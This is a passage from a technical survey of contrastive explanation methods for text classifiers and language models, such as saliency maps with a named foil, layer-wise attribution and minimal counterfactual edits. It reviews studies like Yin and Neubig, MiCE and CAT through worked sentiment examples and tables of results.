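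To test this on a larger scale, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" is paired with the ungrammatical "Katherine can't help himself". A rule identifies the evidence for the right word, here "Katherine". They made maps for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and checked how high the evidence ranked. One of their measures averages $1/r$ over the sentences, where $r$ is the rank of the first piece of evidence, so the score is 1 if evidence always ranks first.

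On average, the contrastive maps did better on both models. The details for GPT-2 are less uniform:

| Evidence | Average distance in tokens | Gradient times input: plain, contrastive | Erasure: plain, contrastive | Random ranking |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Gender of a pronoun | 2.94 | 0.468, 0.791 | 0.764, 0.964 | 0.718 |
| "This" or "these" just before the noun | 1.00 | 0.983, 0.603 | 0.604, 0.363 | 0.449 |
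| The same with an adjective between | 2.05 | 0.354, 0.482 | 0.583, 0.680 | 0.406 |
| Verb separated from its subject | 3.94 | 0.369, 0.631 | 0.434, 0.502 | 0.494 |

In the second row, the plain maps score clearly higher than the contrastive ones, and contrastive erasure does worse than a random ranking. Plain gradient times input probably reaches 0.983 because it tends to favour the last word, which is the evidence in these sentences. When an adjective comes between the evidence and the predicted word, its score falls to 0.354, below random. Yin and Neubig also found that the advantage of naming a foil generally grew with the distance to the evidence. The distant case is the relevant one for sentiment, because a review can be hundreds of words long and the instruction may follow it.

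However, the test measures how well a map agrees with grammar, not how well it reflects what the model used. GPT-2 could produce "herself" because of something other than "Katherine", and an accurate map would then score badly.

Their second experiment tested whether the maps help people predict a model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw sentence beginnings with two possible next words, such as "himself" and "herself", and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. For a given pair, some students saw no explanation, and others saw a map with or without a foil. Yin and Neubig chose sentences on which GPT-2 was right half the time, so students could not succeed by always picking the correct word. The students gave 4,000 answers in total.

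| Explanation | Correct guesses (%) | Students found it useful (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 61.38 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.00 | 62.12 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.62 | 63.88 |
| Erasure | 63.12 | 46.50 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62 | 64.88 |

The foil improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold. If the answers were spread evenly over the five conditions, that is 12 or 13 more correct guesses out of 800. It is also unclear which sentences the gain came from. In the raw percentages, it appears where GPT-2 was wrong, but in the statistical model, which allows for differences between students and word pairs, it appears where GPT-2 was right. The students also found contrastive erasure more useful, and this effect was much larger, but they could find an explanation useful without predicting better.

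The task also suited the contrastive maps, because choosing between two words already involves a contrast. The task is therefore a fair model of the question "positive or negative?" but provides no evidence about the plain question "Why positive?"

Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by the evidence that separated them from a given word. When the fact was "black", other colours formed one group and words for nationality or ethnicity formed another. The groups often differed from the lists of words with the most similar embeddings. Two label words that seem interchangeable, such as "negative" and "bad", may therefore need different evidence, so it is worth comparing their maps before replacing one with the other.

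### Three studies from 2023 and 2024

A transformer's final vector is the sum of what its layers added, so the score of a word is also a sum. ALTI-Logit, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, uses this to calculate how much each token's vector added to the score in each layer. These vectors already mix several words, so the method then divides each amount among the original words. If two vectors add 10 and 4 to a score, and "upon" supplied half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, then "upon" gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

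Ferrando and colleagues found that these maps agreed with the grammatical evidence better than contrastive gradients and erasure did on BLiMP and two similar tests. Tracing the mixing helped most when the evidence was far away. They left out two of the BLiMP sets that Yin and Neubig had used, because words such as "many" and "most" also indicate whether a verb should be plural, so a map that highlighted "many" could be accurate and still fail. They recommend using the method alongside others for debugging, not as a definitive explanation.

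*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was the first of the three to use sentiment labels as label words. It studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out some reasoning before its answer. Wu, Shen and colleagues took 50 film-review excerpts from SST-2 and made maps for the answer, with the opposite label as the foil. When an answer had several tokens, they explained only the first. Their largest model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 25 of the 50 excerpts correctly without reasoning, no better than guessing, and 32 with reasoning. The models sometimes answered "neutral", although the prompt never mentioned it.

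Writing out the reasoning made the scores of the important words in the question smaller, both with and without a foil. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the influence was spread over a longer text. In one example, the word "positively" in the model's own reasoning became important for the answer according to the gradient norms. With such models, a map may correctly show that the model wrote "positive" because it had just written "positively", without showing what in the review led it to write "positively". To find that out, the user would also have to explain the word in the reasoning, with its own foil.

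Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested whether contrastive maps identify the words that affect a model's choice of label. They masked the 10 per cent of a text's tokens that a map ranked highest, then had a second language model fill the gaps with words meant to produce the foil, which was always the runner-up label. They masked 10 per cent more each time until the label changed or they reached half the text. A more faithful map should need less masking to change the label.

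The test used two versions of Gemma-2b, one trained for the specific task and one trained to follow instructions in general. On SST-2, with the smallest of three editing models, the gradient norm required 33.5 per cent masking for the task-trained version, against 44.6 per cent for a random choice of words. The advantage was much smaller for the instruction-following version, at 41.4 against 44.8 per cent. On news articles with four topics, no method consistently beat random choice for the instruction-following version, which is the one most like the models people prompt today.

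Filling the gaps left by removed words matters more for a model that writes the label as a word. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replaced the words that the gradient norm ranked highest with a marker for unknown words, 97.5 per cent of the SST-2 texts became more unusual for the instruction-following version than nearly all the originals. With the three editing models, between 1.4 and 8.3 per cent did. An ordinary deletion test on a prompted model may therefore mostly measure how the model responds to broken text.

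The ranking of the methods is less informative. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random in most of the tests, but for these two methods Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh scaled the fact's map and the foil's map to the same length before subtracting them. As the earlier "film" example showed, this can turn a word that supports both labels equally into evidence for one of them. They also used only five steps for integrated gradients, though its inventors recommend at least 20. They ran every method contrastively, so the tests cannot show whether naming the foil made any of them more faithful.

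### Real mistakes by language models

Tan and colleagues moved from short, selected sentences to the mistakes that models make on common benchmarks. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models in following instructions, mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools, where the input averaged more than 12,000 tokens. For each failure, four language models proposed which token was the first wrong one, and people checked the result. Tan and colleagues then used AttnLRP, the version of LRP that also passes relevance through the attention weights, to explain the score difference between this token and a better one.

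Only 17 per cent (tool use) to 41 per cent (mathematics) of the failures were usable, mainly because their rule required a foil token that put the model back on a correct path. In the instruction-following and tool-use tasks, about two thirds of the failures dropped out because no such token existed or could be found. The rule makes the foil meaningful, but it also limits the analysis to mistakes that one token can repair. A model that misunderstands a review from the start may not make that kind of mistake.

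One usable case came from a request for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", and the foil was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted heavily against the comma, as it did in a larger model, but here it did not. Tan and colleagues found this pattern, in which relevant words carry too little weight, more often than any other.

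For three of the benchmarks, the map over the input explained most of the usable cases. In mathematics, many cases remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance layer by layer. One model, calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, wrote the next digit as 0 instead of 1, an arithmetic error that no word in the prompt explains. In another case, nearly all the relevance came from the marker at the start of the text, which is the same for every input. A prompted sentiment classifier could similarly favor "positive" by default.

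Whether a failure counts as explained also depends on who reads the map. Two people sorted the instruction-following cases by whether the model had given too little weight to relevant words, too much to irrelevant ones, or both. Before discussing the categories, they agreed on only 7 of 18 cases. Afterward, they agreed on 83 per cent of 24 programming cases. The total number of cases is uncertain, because the published percentages imply about 145 usable failures in instruction following, mathematics and programming, but an appendix describes 57 as the complete set.

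That paper's appendix also compares three methods on 60 failures, by masking the highest-ranked tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong one:

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Mistakes removed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 2.0 | 100 |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7 |

The second method, the repair by Ali and colleagues described earlier, gives a result so close to AttnLRP's that either could be used. Both clearly beat the gradient. However, Tan and colleagues counted a mistake as removed when the model preferred any other token, not only the foil. Masking the instruction in a sentiment prompt would count, because the model would stop writing "positive", though it might then write something that is not a label. They also left single-label maps out of the comparison, so it supports their choice of method more than their use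 of a contrast.

### When the provider returns only text

The gradient methods, LRP and ALTI-Logit all need access to the model's internals, which Wu and colleagues cite as an argument for open models. People who use a model through a company's service may get much less access, and what they can still calculate depends on what the service returns.

If the model returns the probabilities of both label words, methods that remove words and run the model again, such as erasure, LIME and SHAP, can explain the contrast without the raw scores, because the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities equals the score difference. If it returns only the few most probable tokens, the foil may not be among them. The user then knows only that the foil is less probable than the last token on the list, which gives the chosen label's minimum lead over the foil but not the exact lead. If a word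 makes the foil more probable but not enough to put it on the list, the user can't see that effect.

If the service returns only text, the user can ask the same question many times with random sampling and count the answers. In the example above, 100 runs would give about 69 answers of "positive" and 6 of "negative". The estimated lead of 2.5 would have a standard error of about 0.44, which is larger than the effect of many single words. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 1,900 runs, and the user has to repeat them for every word removed. If the service always returns the most probable answer, repeating the question adds no information, and the user can see the effect of removing a word only when the label changes.

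Running the same prompt on an open model gives complete maps, but they explain only that model's choice of label. Another model may have chosen the same label based on different words.

### Asking the model why

The easiest method is to ask the model "Why not negative?" This has an advantage over a saliency map because the question names the foil, and the answer can refer to phrases, to something missing from the review, or to the instruction. A fluent answer will often be plausible, but it may not be faithful. The model writes it in a new computation that takes the review and the label as input, and this computation need not repeat the one that produced the label. The explanation also cannot have influenced the choice, because the model wrote it afterwards.

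Reasoning written before the label can influence it, because the model predicts the label from text that includes the reasoning, but it may still be an incomplete explanation of the choice. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that prompts with incorrect reasoning steps kept 80 to 90 per cent of the improvement that correct steps produced, so the content of the steps mattered less than one would expect.

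In one reported example, GPT-J picked out the right words but misread them. It wrote that the phrase "visually bland" had a positive connotation and then labelled the excerpt positive. In 8 of its 18 wrong answers on SST-2, the reasoning had identified words that pointed to the correct label, and in 2 of its 32 right answers it had not. These counts measure whether the reasoning was sensible, not whether the model relied on it, and they come from a small model released in 2021. Newer models write far more plausible explanations, but better writing doesn't make an explanation more faithful.

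So a written answer is best treated as a testable hypothesis. If the model writes that "gorgeous" outweighed "slow", replacing "gorgeous" with a neutral word should reduce the lead of "positive" over "negative", and replacing "slow" should increase it. If neither happens, the explanation is wrong about this review. If both happen, the two words mattered, but the explanation may still omit something, such as an instruction that favours "positive" by 0.8.

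## Removing information or editing the text until the label changes

Replacing a word to see what happens to the label can check an explanation, but the result can also be an explanation itself. In the toy review, deleting "gorgeous" changes the label to "negative", while deleting any other single word leaves it "positive".

No deletion makes "neutral" win. It scores higher than "negative" only when "gorgeous" is the one word left that affects the scores, and then "positive" is far ahead with 2.0. Deleting every word leaves all three labels tied at zero. Getting a neutral review requires writing new words, which is a different experiment from deleting existing ones.

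### The direction that separates two labels

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* starts by removing information inside the network. Its classifiers end in a linear layer without the constants $b_k$, so the score difference between fact $a$ and foil $b$ is simply $u\cdot h$, with $u = w_a - w_b$. The pooled vector $h$ may contain a thousand numbers, but the difference depends only on how far $h$ extends in the direction $u$. The paper therefore replaces $h$ with its projection onto that direction:

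$$C(h) = \frac{u\cdot h}{u\cdot u}\,u .$$

For example, a pooled vector of two numbers, $h = (0.5, 4)$, with label vectors $w_a = (2, 1)$ and $w_b = (0, 1)$, gives scores of 5 and 4. Here $u = (2, 0)$ and $C(h) = (0.5, 0)$, which gives scores of 1 and 0. The projection discards the second number, which added 4 to both scores, much as "film" adds 1.0 to both in the toy review. Contrary to a footnote in the paper, the projection changes the scores of the two labels and preserves only their difference.

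The projection also discards most of the information that rules out the other labels. The paper tested this on a classifier that sorts short biographies into 27 professions, comparing all 27 probabilities before and after the projection. For people labelled "attorney", keeping only the contrast with "paralegal" changed the probabilities much more than keeping only the contrast with "dj" (a divergence of 2.195 against 0.528, where zero means no change). This makes sense if whatever separates attorneys from DJs also separates them from most other professions, while the contrast with paralegals leaves out the evidence that the person works in law.

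The method works only if the last layer is linear and $h$ is its input. In classifiers that have another non-linear layer after pooling, the projection belongs after that layer. If the last layer adds constants to the scores, the projection still preserves the score difference, but the sign of $u\cdot h$ no longer shows which label is ahead.

### Removing a word or a concept

Every projected vector is a multiple of $u$, so it holds no more information about the two labels than their score difference, and it does not show which words that information came from. To find those words, the paper removes something from the input, runs the classifier again and measures how much the fact's relative probability (its share of the two labels' combined probability) falls. The paper also applies the projection before this measurement, but that cannot change the result, because the projection preserves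 the score difference.

To remove a word, the paper replaces it with the mask marker that the network, RoBERTa, saw throughout its original training, so the masked text is not too unusual for it. Removing a concept such as gender takes more steps. One trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from $h$, deletes the direction it relies on, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear classifier can find the concept. Deleting a direction $r$ changes the score difference by

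$$-\frac{(r\cdot h)(u\cdot r)}{r\cdot r}.$$

If $r$ is perpendicular to $u$, nothing changes, no matter how clearly the network represents the concept. The paper warns that this shows only that the last layer did not use the concept, and an earlier layer may have used it.

The paper tests the method on a case with a known answer by planting clues in a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The second sentence began with "Indeed," in every entailment pair and with "Though," in all other pairs. Masking should therefore single out the planted word when either the fact or the foil is "entailment", but not when the comparison is between the other two labels. The results matched this expectation in 98 per cent of 1,000 examples, and in 96 to 97 per cent when the clue marked one of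 the other labels.

On the ordinary version of the dataset, the effect of a concept depended heavily on the foil. Classifiers tend to predict entailment when all the content words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing this overlap concept lowered the relative probability of entailment by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral", but by only 0.006 when it was "contradiction". A single-label explanation would have shown that overlap supports entailment, but not that it does so almost entirely against "neutral".

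Negation words gave a similar contrast. 180 sentences were rewritten by hand to include a negation without changing their meaning, for example from "The street is crowded" to "The street is not empty". The negation moved the classifier towards "contradiction" by 0.195 relative to "entailment" and 0.051 relative to "neutral".

The largest effect in the biographies came from removing gender, which lowered the relative probability of "paralegal" over "attorney" by 0.804. That relative probability can't start above 1, so it must have ended below 0.2 on average, with "attorney" usually the more likely label. In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys are men. The next largest effect was 0.225, for "professor" over "teacher".

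But the 0.804 is probably too high. Nearly all the paralegals are women, so a linear classifier can predict gender partly by recognising paralegals. Deleting the direction it uses then also deletes part of the difference between the two professions. In the paper, masking names and pronouns instead lowered the relative probability of "paralegal" by only 0.105. That figure may be too low, since other words can also reveal a person's gender.

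Rewriting the biographies would avoid both problems. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to change or neutralise every sign of gender in texts about attorneys and paralegals, including honorifics and names inside email addresses, while leaving the rest alone. A second model checks each rewrite. The rewrites are meant to stop classifiers from relying on gender, but they could also be used to measure how much a classifier relies on it.

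### Rewriting the text with MiCE

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses a second network, a version of T5 called the editor, to look for a small rewrite that changes the label to a chosen foil.

The editor first learns to restore missing words from a label and the remaining text. For each training text, the software ranks the tokens by the gradient norm of a label's score, masks between 20 and 55 per cent of them, starting with the highest-ranked, and writes the label in front. Given "positive" and "The film is ___ but slow", for example, the editor should fill the blank with words like "gorgeous".

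To explain a decision, the software masks the highest-ranked tokens of the review and puts the foil in front, so that the editor fills the gaps with words that suit the foil. It tries four amounts of masking, up to 55 per cent, using a binary search to find a small amount that still changes the label to the foil. For each amount, the editor writes 15 versions. If none gets the foil as its label, the software keeps the three with the highest foil probability and edits those again, for up to three rounds.

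Ross and colleagues tested this on 5,000 IMDB film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier that was right 95.9 per cent of the time. They measured edit size as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. Their fluency score compares how well T5 predicts the words of the edited and original texts, and a score of 1 means it predicts both equally well.

| Version of MiCE | Labels changed (%) | Edit size | Fluency |
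|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 100.0 | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Editor trained on randomly masked words | 100.0 | 0.257 | 0.958 |
| Editor without special training | 99.5 | 0.360 | 0.960 |
| No labels given to the editor | 99.4 | 0.369 | 0.966 |

Even an editor that isn't given the foil changes nearly every label, because the search continues until an edit succeeds. A perfect flip rate is therefore weak evidence that the edits are good explanations. Edit size is a better measure for comparing versions of the editor. The fluency scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because T5 was used both to write the edits and to score them.

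An edit size of 0.173 means changing several dozen words in a typical review, which is a lot for a reader to take in. The average edit size rose to 0.261 with six news topics instead of two sentiment labels and the runner-up topic as the foil.

On 76 reviews that people had also edited, the human edits were slightly smaller than MiCE's (0.149 against 0.179), and MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that people had changed. Ross and colleagues point out that the edits need not match, because the people were trying to change the review's meaning, while MiCE edits the text only to change the classifier's label.

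A reviewer praised a film's acting and characters and ended with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" was enough to make the classifier call the review negative, although the praise was still there. To check whether this was an isolated case, Ross and colleagues counted the words involved in 902 very small edits made by MiCE. The words it removed unusually often included high ratings when the target label was negative and low ratings when it was positive. The classifier therefore seems to rely on the rating, sometimes more than on everything else in the review.

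### Words that are not in the text

An edit can also show that something missing from the text matters. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the term **pertinent negative** from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever may have flu or pneumonia. The absence of chills and sputum points to flu, so it belongs in the explanation of the diagnosis.

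They find pertinent negatives by searching for the smallest addition $\delta$ to an input $x$ that changes the label. Leaving out a term that keeps the result realistic, they minimise

$$c\cdot\max\Big\{z_a(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq a} z_k(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big\} + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term falls as another label's score overtakes the fact's, and stops falling once that label is ahead by $\kappa$. The other two terms penalise large additions. In a picture of a handwritten 3, the search found that adding a short line at the top would have turned it into a 5, so the explanation is that the picture shows a 3 partly because that line is absent. The foil here is whichever label is easiest to reach, but the user could choose the foil if the inner maximum were replaced with the chosen label's score.

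Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives from features that count against the label. In the toy review, "slow" counts against "positive", and the pertinent negative is a second complaint, whose absence supports "positive". Even repeating "slow" would change the label to "negative", because the scores would then be 2.2 for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". Pertinent negatives suit a classifier that calls a review positive unless it finds enough complaints.

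The idea is harder to apply to text than to the digits, invoices and brain scans on which it was tested. A picture of a digit has a few hundred pixels to fill in, and most ways of filling them in don't produce a recognizable digit. A review could contain any of thousands of negative words, and the absence of each one is a pertinent negative. Listing these absences explains little unless we know which ones matter for that review.

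Editing can still reveal that a word missing from the text matters. Ross and colleagues trained a question-answering model on data in which the phrase "It is interesting to note that" often came just before the correct answer. The model learned to rely on the phrase, but its test accuracy was 84 per cent, the same as a normal model's. MiCE inserted the phrase in 17.2 per cent of its edits. A saliency map could not have revealed the problem in texts that did not contain the phrase.

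### Editing prompts

MiCE needs gradients, which a company's service may not provide. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, need only the model's responses. Their software splits a prompt into short pieces, masks some of them, lets another network fill the gaps, and runs the model on the result. It looks for the smallest change that satisfies

$$g\big(x_0,\ \mathrm{LLM}(x_0),\ \mathrm{LLM}(x)\big)\ \ge\ \delta,$$

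where $x_0$ is the original prompt, $x$ the edited one, and $g$ a score that the user chooses. It might measure how strongly the new response contradicts the old one. With longer prompts, the software spends a fixed budget of model calls partly on new edits and partly on improving promising ones.

On prompts about moral questions, the search found a contradicting response in 75 to 85 per cent of cases. Asking a model to edit the prompt worked in only 12 to 15 per cent. The comparison favours the search because it could try many edits and select them by their contradiction score, while the model had one attempt.

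The criterion "contradicts the old response" doesn't name a specific foil. For a prompted sentiment classifier, the user can name one by setting $g$ to the score of "negative" minus the score of "positive". The user should then decide which part of the prompt the software may edit. If it may edit the instruction, the smallest edit could be to ask for the opposite label, which would explain nothing about the review.

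Random sampling can also change the label. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that running the same prompt twice may give different outputs, so they ask how an edit changes the probability of a certain kind of output, such as text with negative sentiment. The more edits a search tries, the more likely it is that one will appear to work by chance. If a model answers "negative" 6 per cent of the time without any edit, running 20 ineffective edits once each has a 71 per cent chance of producing at least one "negative" answer.

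Some newer methods use a language model to write the edits, which makes it easy to name the foil. *Macro* (2026), for example, gives the model the text, its original label and a target label, and requests a new version in any of several languages. An example in the prompt changes the label of "Trust in God and do not be afraid" from "faith" to "recommendation" by rewriting the sentence as "Be kind to others and forgive those who wrong you." The new sentence has the right label but keeps almost nothing of the old one. The prompt also tells the model to identify the phrases that determined the label, but the model's answer is only a guess about what the classifier relied on.

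Feedback from the classifier can correct such guesses, though not reliably. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises its edit over several rounds. In one example from natural language inference, the sentence "A man making designs in the dirt outside" had the label "neutral", and the foil was "contradiction". The second edit, about a man cleaning a carpet indoors, changed the label to the foil. The third edit added the original scene back, and the label returned to "neutral". In the fourth, the language model described the new scene as "in total contradiction to the original scene", but the label stayed "neutral".

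### "Why not negative?" or "What would make it negative?"

Ross and colleagues argue that a minimal edit answers the contrastive question because it changes the features that separate the fact from the foil. Suppose someone asks where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". Changing "not in use" to "in use" makes the answer "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" makes it "in the laundry hamper". The part of the question that must be edited depends on the foil, as Lipton's account requires.

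The argument works when the edit replaces the feature responsible for the fact, but a small edit need not do that. Add a word to the toy classifier, "awful", which lowers the positive score by 2.0 and raises the negative one by 2.0. Replacing any of the six words in the review with "awful" now changes the label to "negative". Four of the possible edits are:

| Edit | Positive | Negative |
|---|---:|---:|
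| Delete "gorgeous" | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Replace "gorgeous" with "awful" | −1.3 | 5.1 |
| Replace "film" with "awful" | −0.3 | 3.1 |
| Replace "slow" with "awful" | 1.2 | 2.6 |

All four edits change one word, so we can't choose between them by size. The last one produces the most natural sentence, "The film is gorgeous but awful". A reader who assumes the edited word is the reason for the label would conclude that the classifier labelled the review positive because of "slow", even though that word counted most against "positive".

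Measuring the removal and the insertion separately avoids the confusion. Taking out "slow" increases the lead of "positive" over "negative" by 2.0, and putting in "awful" reduces it by 4.0, so the new word is responsible for the whole change of label. Taking out "gorgeous", however, would have been enough to change the label. In a transformer the two parts may interact, but masking the old word still shows whether the label changes before anything replaces it. If it does, the edit helps answer "Why not negative?" If only the new word changes the label, the edit mainly answers "What would make it negative?" Researchers also draw this distinction for images.

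The absence of "awful" is still part of why the review isn't negative. But adding "awful" would also make "The film is gorgeous" negative, and would probably do the same to most other positive reviews. Like the job application in the hiring example, the word's absence is necessary for the outcome but does little to explain this case.

With real classifiers, many different small edits can also change the label. In *Let the CAT out of the bag*, Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021) discuss the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says", which a classifier labelled science and technology rather than business. Changing "technologies" to "jobs" switches the label to business, but so does changing "time" to "investment". They consider the first edit more informative, and their method, CAT, prefers edits that clearly change a small number of topics, such as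 medicine or politics, according to a separate set of classifiers.

In two studies with 75 people in total, participants predicted the original label better from CAT's edits than from those of MiCE and an older method, and they preferred CAT's edits. However, the topics that CAT reports come from other classifiers, so they may make an edit easier to understand without showing why the classifier being explained changed its label. When "lawn" replaced "break" in one sentence, CAT reported that the topic of electronics had been removed, which is an implausible reason for the label to change.

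CAT also needed much smaller edits than MiCE, averaging 0.11 against 0.35 on Yelp reviews and 0.19 against 0.42 on news. So a "minimal" edit is only the smallest that a particular search found. Ross and colleagues accept that part of a MiCE edit might have been enough to change the label.

Logicians use a stricter definition. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the decision when all of them change, but not when only some do. The pair "film" and "gorgeous" fails this test because deleting "gorgeous" alone changes the label. The pair still counts as a counterfactual explanation under *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), which shows that every contrastive explanation is a counterfactual one, but that the reverse does not always hold. Neither definition specifies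 a foil, since any change of label counts, and several different sets of features can satisfy either one.

Some edits change the label only because of a quirk in the classifier. One of CAT's examples is a headline about a decision on "File-Swapping" that pleased the owner of Kazaa, a file-sharing service. When "Salary" replaced "File", the classifier labeled the headline as sports news. Such an edit is faithful, because the classifier did change the label, but a single case may reveal only an odd reaction to an odd phrase. The film ratings are more convincing because the same pattern appeared in many edits of ordinary reviews.

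Edits and highlights also miss different things. An edit towards "negative" need not change words that already favour "negative", so deleting "gorgeous" does not show how close "slow" had brought the review to that label. The contrastive saliency map shows this with a value of −2.0 for "slow". However, a search for edits can remove several words together, so it can detect the joint effect of "gorgeous" and "stunning" in the earlier example, while erasing one word at a time misses it.

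*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) tries to use edits to improve highlights. A language model names the three most important words in a film review, rewrites the review to reverse its label, and then uses the rewrite to reconsider its choice. The three words must come from the original review. If the rewrite changed "slow" to "awful", the model could not name "awful", but it might move "slow" up the list even though "slow" had counted against the original label.
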